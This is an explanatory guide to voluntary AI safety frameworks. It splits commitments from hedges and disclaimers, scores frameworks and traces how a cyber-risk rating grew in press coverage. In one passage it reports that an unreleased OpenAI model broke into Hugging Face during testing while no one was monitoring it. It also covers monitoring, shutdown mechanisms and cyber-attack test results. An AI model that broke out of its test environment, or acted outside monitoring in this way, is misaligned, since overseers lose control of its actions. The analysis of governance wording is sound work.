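# Claims and disclaimers in voluntary AI governance frameworks: how to read, test and write them

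## Voluntary AI frameworks and the statements they make

A voluntary AI framework is a policy, pledge or standard on the safety or trustworthiness of artificial intelligence that an organisation adopts by choice. The best-known ones come from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Officials, corporate buyers, journalists and investors read them, mostly to find out whether a company is controlling its risks. The frameworks contain both firm statements and qualifications.

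Four kinds of document are common: joint pledges, companies' own safety frameworks, reports on particular models or risks, and management standards and their certificates. They differ in who writes them, who they are written for, and who can change them.

### From joint pledges to company frameworks

In July 2023, seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments that included security testing before release and ways of marking AI-generated content. That same year METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a more specific approach, in which a company would write down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections it would need before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

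At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company promised to publish its own framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protections. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no protection could keep the risk below the threshold. Under the commitments, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly.

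A pledge like this is meant for the general public and other governments, and no signatory can rewrite it alone. But each signatory decides how to carry it out, and the Seoul text doesn't assign an outside body to check. Pledges of this type still appear, including the recent Paris Call of November 2026, but most of the detail is now in the companies' own documents.

### Company safety frameworks

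In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a frontier safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members all have frameworks, gives a looser figure of "more than a dozen" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. METR's list is better to use because it names each document.

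The core of a framework is a conditional plan. The developer names a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and sets out what it will do if testing shows that a model has reached it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Not every framework contains the whole plan, so knowing that a company has one tells a reader very little about what is in it. METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve frameworks it examined, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework deals with matters such as malware and illegal discrimination.

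A company writes its own framework for its staff and the public, and can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body of trustees. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months, so any quotation from the policy needs a version number.

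Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed in substance between versions. Anthropic introduced version 2.2 (2025) as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. In version 3.4, it calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model where necessary if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

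The argument has some force, since a risk that several companies create remains when one of them stops. But it could also lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each developer judges its own risk against what the others are doing and the level they all accept gradually rises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0, where the change began. Either way, a reader who still relies on the 2025 wording will wrongly think that Anthropic's promise is unconditional.

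OpenAI has two frameworks. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its November report on new models still groups findings under version 2's three risk categories. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices correspond to Californian and European requirements. Anthropic likewise deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A reader may therefore find two similarly named documents from one company, one setting out its own approach to severe risks and the other written with regulators in mind.

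California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York has passed its own law. These frameworks are still voluntary in that companies choose much of their content, but ignoring them can now have legal consequences.

Legal deadlines have also led companies to keep revising their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached. So the version numbers in METR's December list, such as 3.0 for Google DeepMind, are only a starting point for these five companies.

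### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model. The developer's staff write it for customers, researchers and the press, and the developer can amend it later. A current example is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, which covers two models, Astra and Sol. Its topics include training data, use inside the company, threshold assessments and safeguards, and it has a change log.

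The ratings in the card are easy to repeat but hard to interpret alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models are at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra is at High for AI self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework defines "Critical" and sets out what OpenAI must do about it. Samadi (2026) explains in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that a system card compresses a long internal file, so readers may see the outcome without the evidence behind it. They can use the framework to identify which internal assessments to ask about.

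Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, rather than with each model release. Each report describes the risks of all the company's publicly deployed models, and of some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify those risks. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers create, the board and the Trust must approve it too. The company publishes a redacted version and shares the full text with at least 200 employees.

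### Standards and certificates

Standards bodies write their frameworks for organisations of every kind, and only they can change the text. ISO 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI. An independent certifier can check a company against it and issue a certificate, which covers only the part of the organisation examined. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Samadi notes that it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

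A company chooses how to describe its relation to a standard. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its approach "is informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, among other things. This modest statement would be true of a company that had read both documents and adopted half of each, and it does not imply that OpenAI holds a certificate.

### Claims, commitments and the words around them

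All these documents consist of a few basic types of statement. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that can be true or false | "Our filter blocked 97% of the weapons questions in our test." |
| Commitment | A statement about what the organisation will do, which it can keep or break | "We will test every new model for hacking skills before release." |
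| Hedge | Wording that weakens a claim or commitment | "We will test new models before release where appropriate." |
| Disclaimer | A separate statement that limits what readers may rely on | "This policy describes current practice and creates no obligations." |
| Claim inflation | The growth of a claim beyond its evidence | The 97% test result turns into "Our filter prevents weapons misuse." |
| Implied assurance | A promise or fact that reasonable readers take from a text although it is not stated outright | "Our safety board reviews every release." Readers assume that the board can stop one. |

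Some sentences are harder to classify. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that "we do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In the present tense, this is a claim about how the company behaves, and past releases can prove it false. Most readers will also take it as a commitment about the next release, so it is sensible to treat it as both.

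Some hedges are warnings rather than evasions, because they weaken a claim of safety. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it dropped the hedge and said it believed the model met the threshold. A hedge should be revised as evidence comes in, and one that stays in place year after year, whatever the test results, deserves more suspicion.

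Readers need to check exactly what a disclaimer removes. Anthropic's policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". The disclaimer applies to reaching the goals, but the company still commits to reporting whether it reached them, and readers can hold it to that.

Claim inflation can happen in a single step and without bad faith. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though the amount varies substantially. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which applies the same fraction to the whole machine instead of only the computing power used to run the monitored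 models.

### Guidance for the company, accountability to everyone else

Companies have described their frameworks in two ways that are in some tension. OpenAI writes that it created its Preparedness Framework "to give us a guide" for spotting progress in capability and planning a response. In 2025, Anthropic called its framework "a public commitment", which suggests a different purpose, letting outsiders hold the company to its word.

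Internal guidance has to work even though nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, says it describes thresholds in words instead of numbers to keep flexibility. Such flexibility is reasonable for staff who must decide quickly what to do about a model that surprised them, but accountability requires statements that outsiders can check against the company's conduct.

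Under its policy, Anthropic will keep its safeguards in line with their description in a risk report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. This is workable for an engineer, who can change a safeguard when necessary and log the change. But a bank that chose the product because of that safeguard may not hear of the change for some time, since the reports come every three to six months. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. Even so, it could drop the safeguard the bank relied on without breaking this commitment.

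The Astra episode of August 2026 shows the same split. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model "reaches" the Critical threshold. For three and a half weeks, OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that Astra had reached it. The loose wording did no visible harm inside the company, because OpenAI did not wait for certainty before pausing the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. But the word "reaches" leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to pause that work. If OpenAI had carried on as before, it could have argued that the duty had not yet begun, and an outside critic would have had trouble proving otherwise.

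Some evidence also favors loosely worded frameworks. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, and that most of the company's Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023. A rigid list of monitored systems from that year would hardly have covered this case. Yet looser wording gives outsiders less to test, and the Future of Life Institute found that the newest frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. Employees can often manage without these because they can ask the colleague who wrote an unclear sentence what it means, but buyers and regulators have to rely on the text.

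## Breaking a framework into claims and marking its hedges

One sentence in a safety framework can contain a fact, a promise and a limit on that promise. To judge it, a reader has to split it into single statements, label each one as a fact, a prediction, a commitment or an aspiration, and mark its hedges.

### Splitting and labelling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a good passage to practise on, its plan for models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections, which include filters, access controls and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. It says that "specifics may change" but that the measures will stay at least as strong, and that it will publish updates. It also expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but "cannot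 make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting.

In this passage, Anthropic states one fact, that the protections include filters, access controls and rewards. It makes two commitments, to keep the protections at least as strong and to publish updates, and one prediction, that it will continue to meet the industry standard. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic expresses an aspiration when it writes that it "will strive to advance" its recommendations to the industry.

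The labels matter because each type of statement fails in a different way. A statement of fact can be false when the company publishes it. A prediction can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. A company breaks a commitment by not doing what it said, but it can miss an aspiration for years and still truthfully say that it is striving. The word "will" doesn't reliably distinguish commitments from aspirations, since Anthropic uses it both for what it will maintain and for what it will strive to do.

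The word "and" usually joins two statements that a reader should judge separately. "Or" gives the company a choice, so it can keep its word by taking the easier option. Anthropic's promise to keep its safeguards as described or report the changes, discussed earlier, gives it such a choice.

### Seven kinds of hedge

Weak verbs are the easiest hedges to spot. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had promised in the February version of its framework to notify law enforcement immediately, but wrote only "we may notify" them in the August 2025 version. "May" doesn't commit xAI to notifying anyone. "Aim to" is slightly stronger because it commits a company to trying. Anthropic, for example, "will aim to minimize redactions" in its risk reports, so it would at least need to explain a report with half its pages blacked out.

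A condition leaves the verb firm but makes the duty depend on something else. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, says it will seek outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", but doesn't say who decides. Some conditions are not a problem because anyone can see whether they are met. For example, Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy only if there is one.

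A company can also narrow the scope of a commitment. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to check whether it followed its policy, but the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that Anthropic had completed every report on time even if the safeguards described in those reports had failed. Limits on scope often appear in footnotes. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy changed only a footnote, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop.

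With stated uncertainty, a company admits the limits of what it knows. Examples are OpenAI's "cannot rule out" about Astra and Anthropic's "cannot make guarantees" about attackers.

Management discretion leaves the decision to the company's leaders. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

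Discretion is harder to notice when it is part of a definition. Several of Anthropic's commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents from November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models". Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. But if the company has met the threshold and none of its released models has, the policy doesn't make clear which of the duties tied to "highly capable"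 models have begun. Outsiders may also date the crossing differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

Some exceptions depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" an attack, so an ability that a rival's model already offers may not count. Google DeepMind's third framework allows the company to weigh how much risk a release adds to the risk competitors have already created. Anthropic's promise to delay a model when the company is ahead lasts only while it believes its lead is significant.

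The right to revise applies to everything else in the document. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document". In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, a short interval led to rushed and weaker tests. That may well have been sensible, but anyone who had counted on quarterly testing lost it. A revision clause is less worrying when it sets a minimum, as in Anthropic's promise that its protections against weapons misuse may change but not get weaker.

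### Hedges that inform and hedges that only remove a duty

A hedge helps readers if they can tell what evidence would make the company change it. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards, as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success because it had a technical path in mind but the work was still research. Readers learned that failure was a real possibility, why, and when to check. Anthropic reported completing the goal on 6 October.

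Graded wording can also show where an argument is weakest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe, unnoticed flaw in their goals that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four arguments for this, two supporting the conclusion that such a flaw is "unlikely" and two supporting only "somewhat unlikely". The overall rating is stronger than any one of the arguments supports, so it depends on them being at least partly independent, which a critic can question.

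"As appropriate" makes no factual claim, so no evidence would ever make it unnecessary. Its only effect is to leave a decision with the company. There can be good reasons for that flexibility, but a reader should still record that the phrase removes the duty. "Cannot make guarantees" falls between this kind of hedge and one that evidence could remove. It comes with a reason, but it would be true of any safeguard at any time, so readers learn little from it about this one.

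The same test works on the other kinds of hedge. The limit on Anthropic's yearly check, for example, is informative because readers learn from it exactly what the reviewer will not examine.

### Counting what still binds

The paragraph on reports of noncompliance in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy splits into ten consecutive commitments. Shortened, they are that Anthropic:

1. will maintain a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name;
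2. will offer more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer;
3. will promptly investigate each report;
4. will take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if a report proves true;
5. will document each report and its findings;
6. will update the board every quarter;
7. will promptly notify the board if it determines that a report is true and involves a material safety risk;
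8. "may provide public notice" of such a case;
9. will protect people who report from retaliation;
10. will include a board member among the recipients if the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The table goes through the seven kinds of hedge in turn and removes a commitment if a hedge leaves Anthropic free not to act or leaves nothing definite to hold the company to.

| Hedge | What it removes | Still binding |
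|---|---|---|
| Weak verb | Public notice, which Anthropic only "may" give | 9 |
| Condition | Corrective action, which need only be "appropriate and proportional" | 8 |
| Narrowed scope | Nothing. The rule about board members covers only one officer, but it binds there | 8 |
| Stated uncertainty | Nothing | 8 |
| Management discretion | Prompt notice to the board, which depends on Anthropic's own finding | 7 |
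| Competitors' conduct | Nothing | 7 |
| Right to revise | Nothing today, though a later version could change all seven | 7 |

Seven out of ten is a good result, and losing prompt notice is less serious than it looks because the board still hears about every report each quarter. The count involves judgement. A stricter reader would also strike out the investigation, since "promptly" sets no deadline, and a more lenient one would keep the corrective action, since doing nothing about a proven breach would hardly be proportional.

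Other parts of the same policy do much worse. The policy is most firm about Anthropic's internal procedures and least firm about when Anthropic would stop. An appendix lists three commitments that concern competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and can't yet show that the risk is contained. It will match its rivals' protections if all of them have strong ones. It will make "a significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. All three depend on what competitors do and on what Anthropic can find out about it, so the count falls from three to zero in one step.

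### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and four colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, did this kind of reading on a much larger scale. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, which produced 780 scores. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

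Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but they are measured against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational and that comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A framework that copied the best provision on every criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

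Google DeepMind scored 20%, one point below Meta, although other rankings place it well ahead. The paper attributes this partly to discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Most frameworks also used discretionary language about pausing development, where a firm promise would matter most.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. In its second framework, Google DeepMind said it "will" update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It changed this to "may" in the third. The second framework also defined one research threshold with an example, twice the rate of progress in 2020–2024,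 where the third refers only to "historical rates". The second named three councils that reviewed decisions, and the third mentions an "appropriate governance function". According to the study, such edits might reflect learning, or a change in what a company discloses rather than in what it does. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without a change log that gives reasons.

The study's authors stress that a published text does not show what a company does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might do far more than it writes down and score badly. The scores measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. SaferAI had also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

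The scores are also tied to particular versions. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, and the authors did not score version 3.

### What Anthropic changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the latest. The table compares version 3.4 with version 2.2, from May 2025, wherever a commitment became weaker or stronger.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Change |
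|---|---|---|---|
| Training and releasing dangerous models | None without protections that keep risk acceptable | Anthropic's own plan, plus industry recommendations it won't promise to follow alone | Weaker |
| Safeguards for future models | Standards with set requirements | A strong argument that the risk is contained | Less specific |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower at automating entry-level research | One threshold, at replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of progress | Applies later |
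| Telling the US government | Notice when a model needs more than the basic protections | No such commitment | Removed |
| Publishing risk assessments | Summaries for the public and staff | A risk report every three to six months, with the full text for at least 200 employees | Stronger |
| Outside review | Input from experts during assessments | A public review if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions | Stronger |
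| Reports of noncompliance | An anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Several recipients and quarterly updates to the board | Stronger |

Anthropic weakened its commitments about how much risk it will accept and strengthened those about telling people and letting them check. Its main reason for the first change is the competition argument described earlier, that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. This argument shapes the whole policy in version 3.4. Version 2.2 contained a smaller form of it, in which Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards.

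Anthropic gives other reasons for the details. It found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". The research threshold was hard to apply even before the rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.4 changed the threshold again, so that Anthropic will not treat it as crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down and the overall pace stays the same. It argues that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. The policy's change log does not specifically explain the promise to notify the government, but refers readers to a separate post for the reasoning behind version 3.0. What Anthropic must now report is set out in its separate compliance documents.

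Even a careful change log needs checking against the text. On its website, Anthropic described the two main edits in version 3.1 as minor and said neither significantly changed the substance. The more exact log inside the policy lists "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. Anthropic has also cut back the part of the policy it had strengthened. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted risk reports. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a lightly redacted version, because Anthropic is growing and some of the material is highly sensitive.

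One of the people who developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023 recalls in *responsible scaling policy v3* that a main goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections, it would have a strong reason to build them quickly. Anthropic hopes its public roadmap will have the same effect, but a goal that the company may miss presumably puts less pressure on it than a rule that stops training. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

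Whether the public lost a real protection depends on whether Anthropic would have stopped under the old text, which outsiders can't observe. If it wouldn't have, the new version is just more accurate.

A company may do more than its wording commits it to. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". In the terms used here, the pause is a fact and the plan to formalise it is an aspiration, and neither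 is yet a commitment about the next model.

### The Paris Call, statement by statement

The official copies of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, differ, so anyone analysing or quoting it should first say which copy they are using. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, with a note that the statement is open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. In the text itself, the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not.

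The part about developers splits into six statements. Two are fairly firm commitments, one to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the other to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". That limit matters because a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

The commitment to outside testing has far more hedges. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never used an outside evaluator could argue that continuing without one is consistent with its existing practices.

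The remaining three statements require very little. Developers are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which would be true even of a company that never finished the work. They "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. They also "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and rigorous internal testing. Despite the "must", no developer has promised to do any of this, because the main verb is "recognize".

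In the Call's firmest-sounding sentence, all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds a duty only where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory, because companies must already follow any standard that is law and have nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised one. The sentence also commits them to independent evaluation with no "where appropriate", which conflicts with the weaker wording in the developers' own part. A company under pressure would probably point to the weaker wording because it is more specific.

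The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, but the Call doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. For serious incidents, they recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". None of these commitments has a deadline.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Call sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. That is fair for most of the text, but the shutdown commitment is stronger. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, and a customer or official could ask any signatory to describe its shutdown mechanism.

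## Tracing a claim from the test result to the headline

A claim can be accurate in a company's own report and wrong in the next day's news, even if everyone who repeated it was trying to be fair. To find out where it changed, a reader can collect every version, sort them by date, reduce each to one sentence, and compare each sentence with the one before. The reader can check for changes in what the claim covers, how strong the verb is, how much doubt it expresses, and whose authority it relies on.

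### Five ways a claim grows

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of inflation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | "Our filter blocked 97% of the nerve-agent questions in our test." | "The filter blocks 97% of dangerous questions." |
| Lost hedge | "The model may be able to find unknown software flaws." | "The model can find unknown software flaws." |
| Intention restated as a fact | "We designed the monitor to catch misuse." | "The monitor catches misuse." |
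| Technical term read in its everyday sense | "The model has reached our High threshold, so it needs extra safeguards." | "The model is highly dangerous." |
| Borrowed authority | "ISO 42001 informed our process." | "Our process meets ISO 42001." |

Corporate buyers, who often ask suppliers about standards, are most concerned with borrowed authority. Hogan Lovells' *AI-washing* warns about companies that suggest they are already aligned with the EU's AI Act, or with its rules on digital resilience in finance, when their systems don't support the claim. A buyer who hears "aligned" should ask which requirements the company meets and who checked.

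### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its cybersecurity rating is a good claim to trace because the company published detailed test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* had placed the previous model below the High threshold. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

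OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases its rating on three tests, each with its own early-warning threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It did about as well as its predecessor on professional-level hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to check whether a model can reliably exploit real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI had kept the earlier model below High partly because it wasn't consistent enough, so the three-point difference may have decided that part of the rating.

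The model improved most on the third test, the Cyber Range, where it had to carry out complete attacks in simulated networks. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), up from eight for its predecessor. A pass meant at least one success in 16 trials, so 80% is not the rate at which its attacks worked. A model with a 10% chance of success in each trial would have about an 81% chance of passing a scenario (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81).

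OpenAI acknowledges that the test's simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack, and that they contain less clutter than real networks, which makes the best route easier to find. Some of the successes were still impressive. In one scenario, the model noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, figured out how it worked and broke in, without the hints that earlier models had needed.

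The card also contains a small error about one of the three failures, a scenario called Leaked Token. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it, but the results table lists GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The table is probably right, because the overall pass rates of 60% and 53% are consistent only with that version. Anyone tracing a claim should check the original source's figures this way before blaming later writers for an error.

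OpenAI also gave the model to Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems. Irregular's CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges. On Irregular's other tests, the model did much better than its predecessor at attacking simulated networks (86% against 68%), about the same at evading detection (53% against 52%), and slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%).

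OpenAI considers strong results on its three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, and it "cannot be certain" that the model has the abilities in the definition. Because it also "cannot rule out" that the model has them, it decided to treat the model as High and apply the matching safeguards. The rating is therefore a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and OpenAI did not present it as a measurement.

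### How the doubt disappeared

Press coverage began to exaggerate the claim before the model came out. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. Axios' headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), presents this precaution as the company's forecast. Axios also described the next level up, Critical, as the point at which models are unsafe to release. That is roughly what "critical" suggests in everyday English, but OpenAI's framework allows Critical models to be released with enough safeguards, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

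In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the coming updates would reach High. The Decoder reported the prediction under the headline *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. The public had read that High was likely, and then that it was certain, before OpenAI published any test results for the model.

The table follows the claim from the test to the headlines of three outlets that covered the release. Fortune's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) is the longest account of the three. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, stayed closest to OpenAI's wording, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code* went furthest from it.

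| Version | The claim | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model passed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 trials, with no defenders present | |
| Body of the card | It passed all three early-warning thresholds, so OpenAI "cannot rule out" High | Little, since the failures and limits appear nearby |
| Introduction to the card | OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it reaches the threshold | The numbers, and the outside benchmark on which it solved nothing |
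| OpenAI's launch post, as Goldman reports it | OpenAI has no "definitive evidence" that it can fully automate cyberattacks | The doubt about the rating itself |
| Altman's post on X | It is the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high'" | All doubt |
| Goldman's article | In OpenAI's view, it "has crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold" | The difference between capability and risk |
| Sherwood News' headline | It is the "first AI model with 'high capability' risk" | The limit to OpenAI's own models |

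Altman dropped the hedge, and journalists who wrote that the model "hit" High were repeating what the company's chief executive had told them. A reporter could have caught the difference by opening the system card, which came out the same day. But putting most of the blame on the press would be unfair, because the company published two versions of its claim and Altman's was shorter and easier to quote.

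The change in the launch post is harder to notice because the phrase "definitive evidence" remains. In the card, OpenAI says it lacks definitive evidence that the model reaches High, but in Goldman's account of the post, it lacks definitive evidence that the model can fully automate cyberattacks. SecurityBrief Asia has nearly the same wording, which suggests that the change began with OpenAI. A reader of the post's version will reasonably think that the model is certainly at High and that the only open question is whether it can do something more extreme. To tell whether a hedge has survived, a reader has to check that its words still apply to the same claim.

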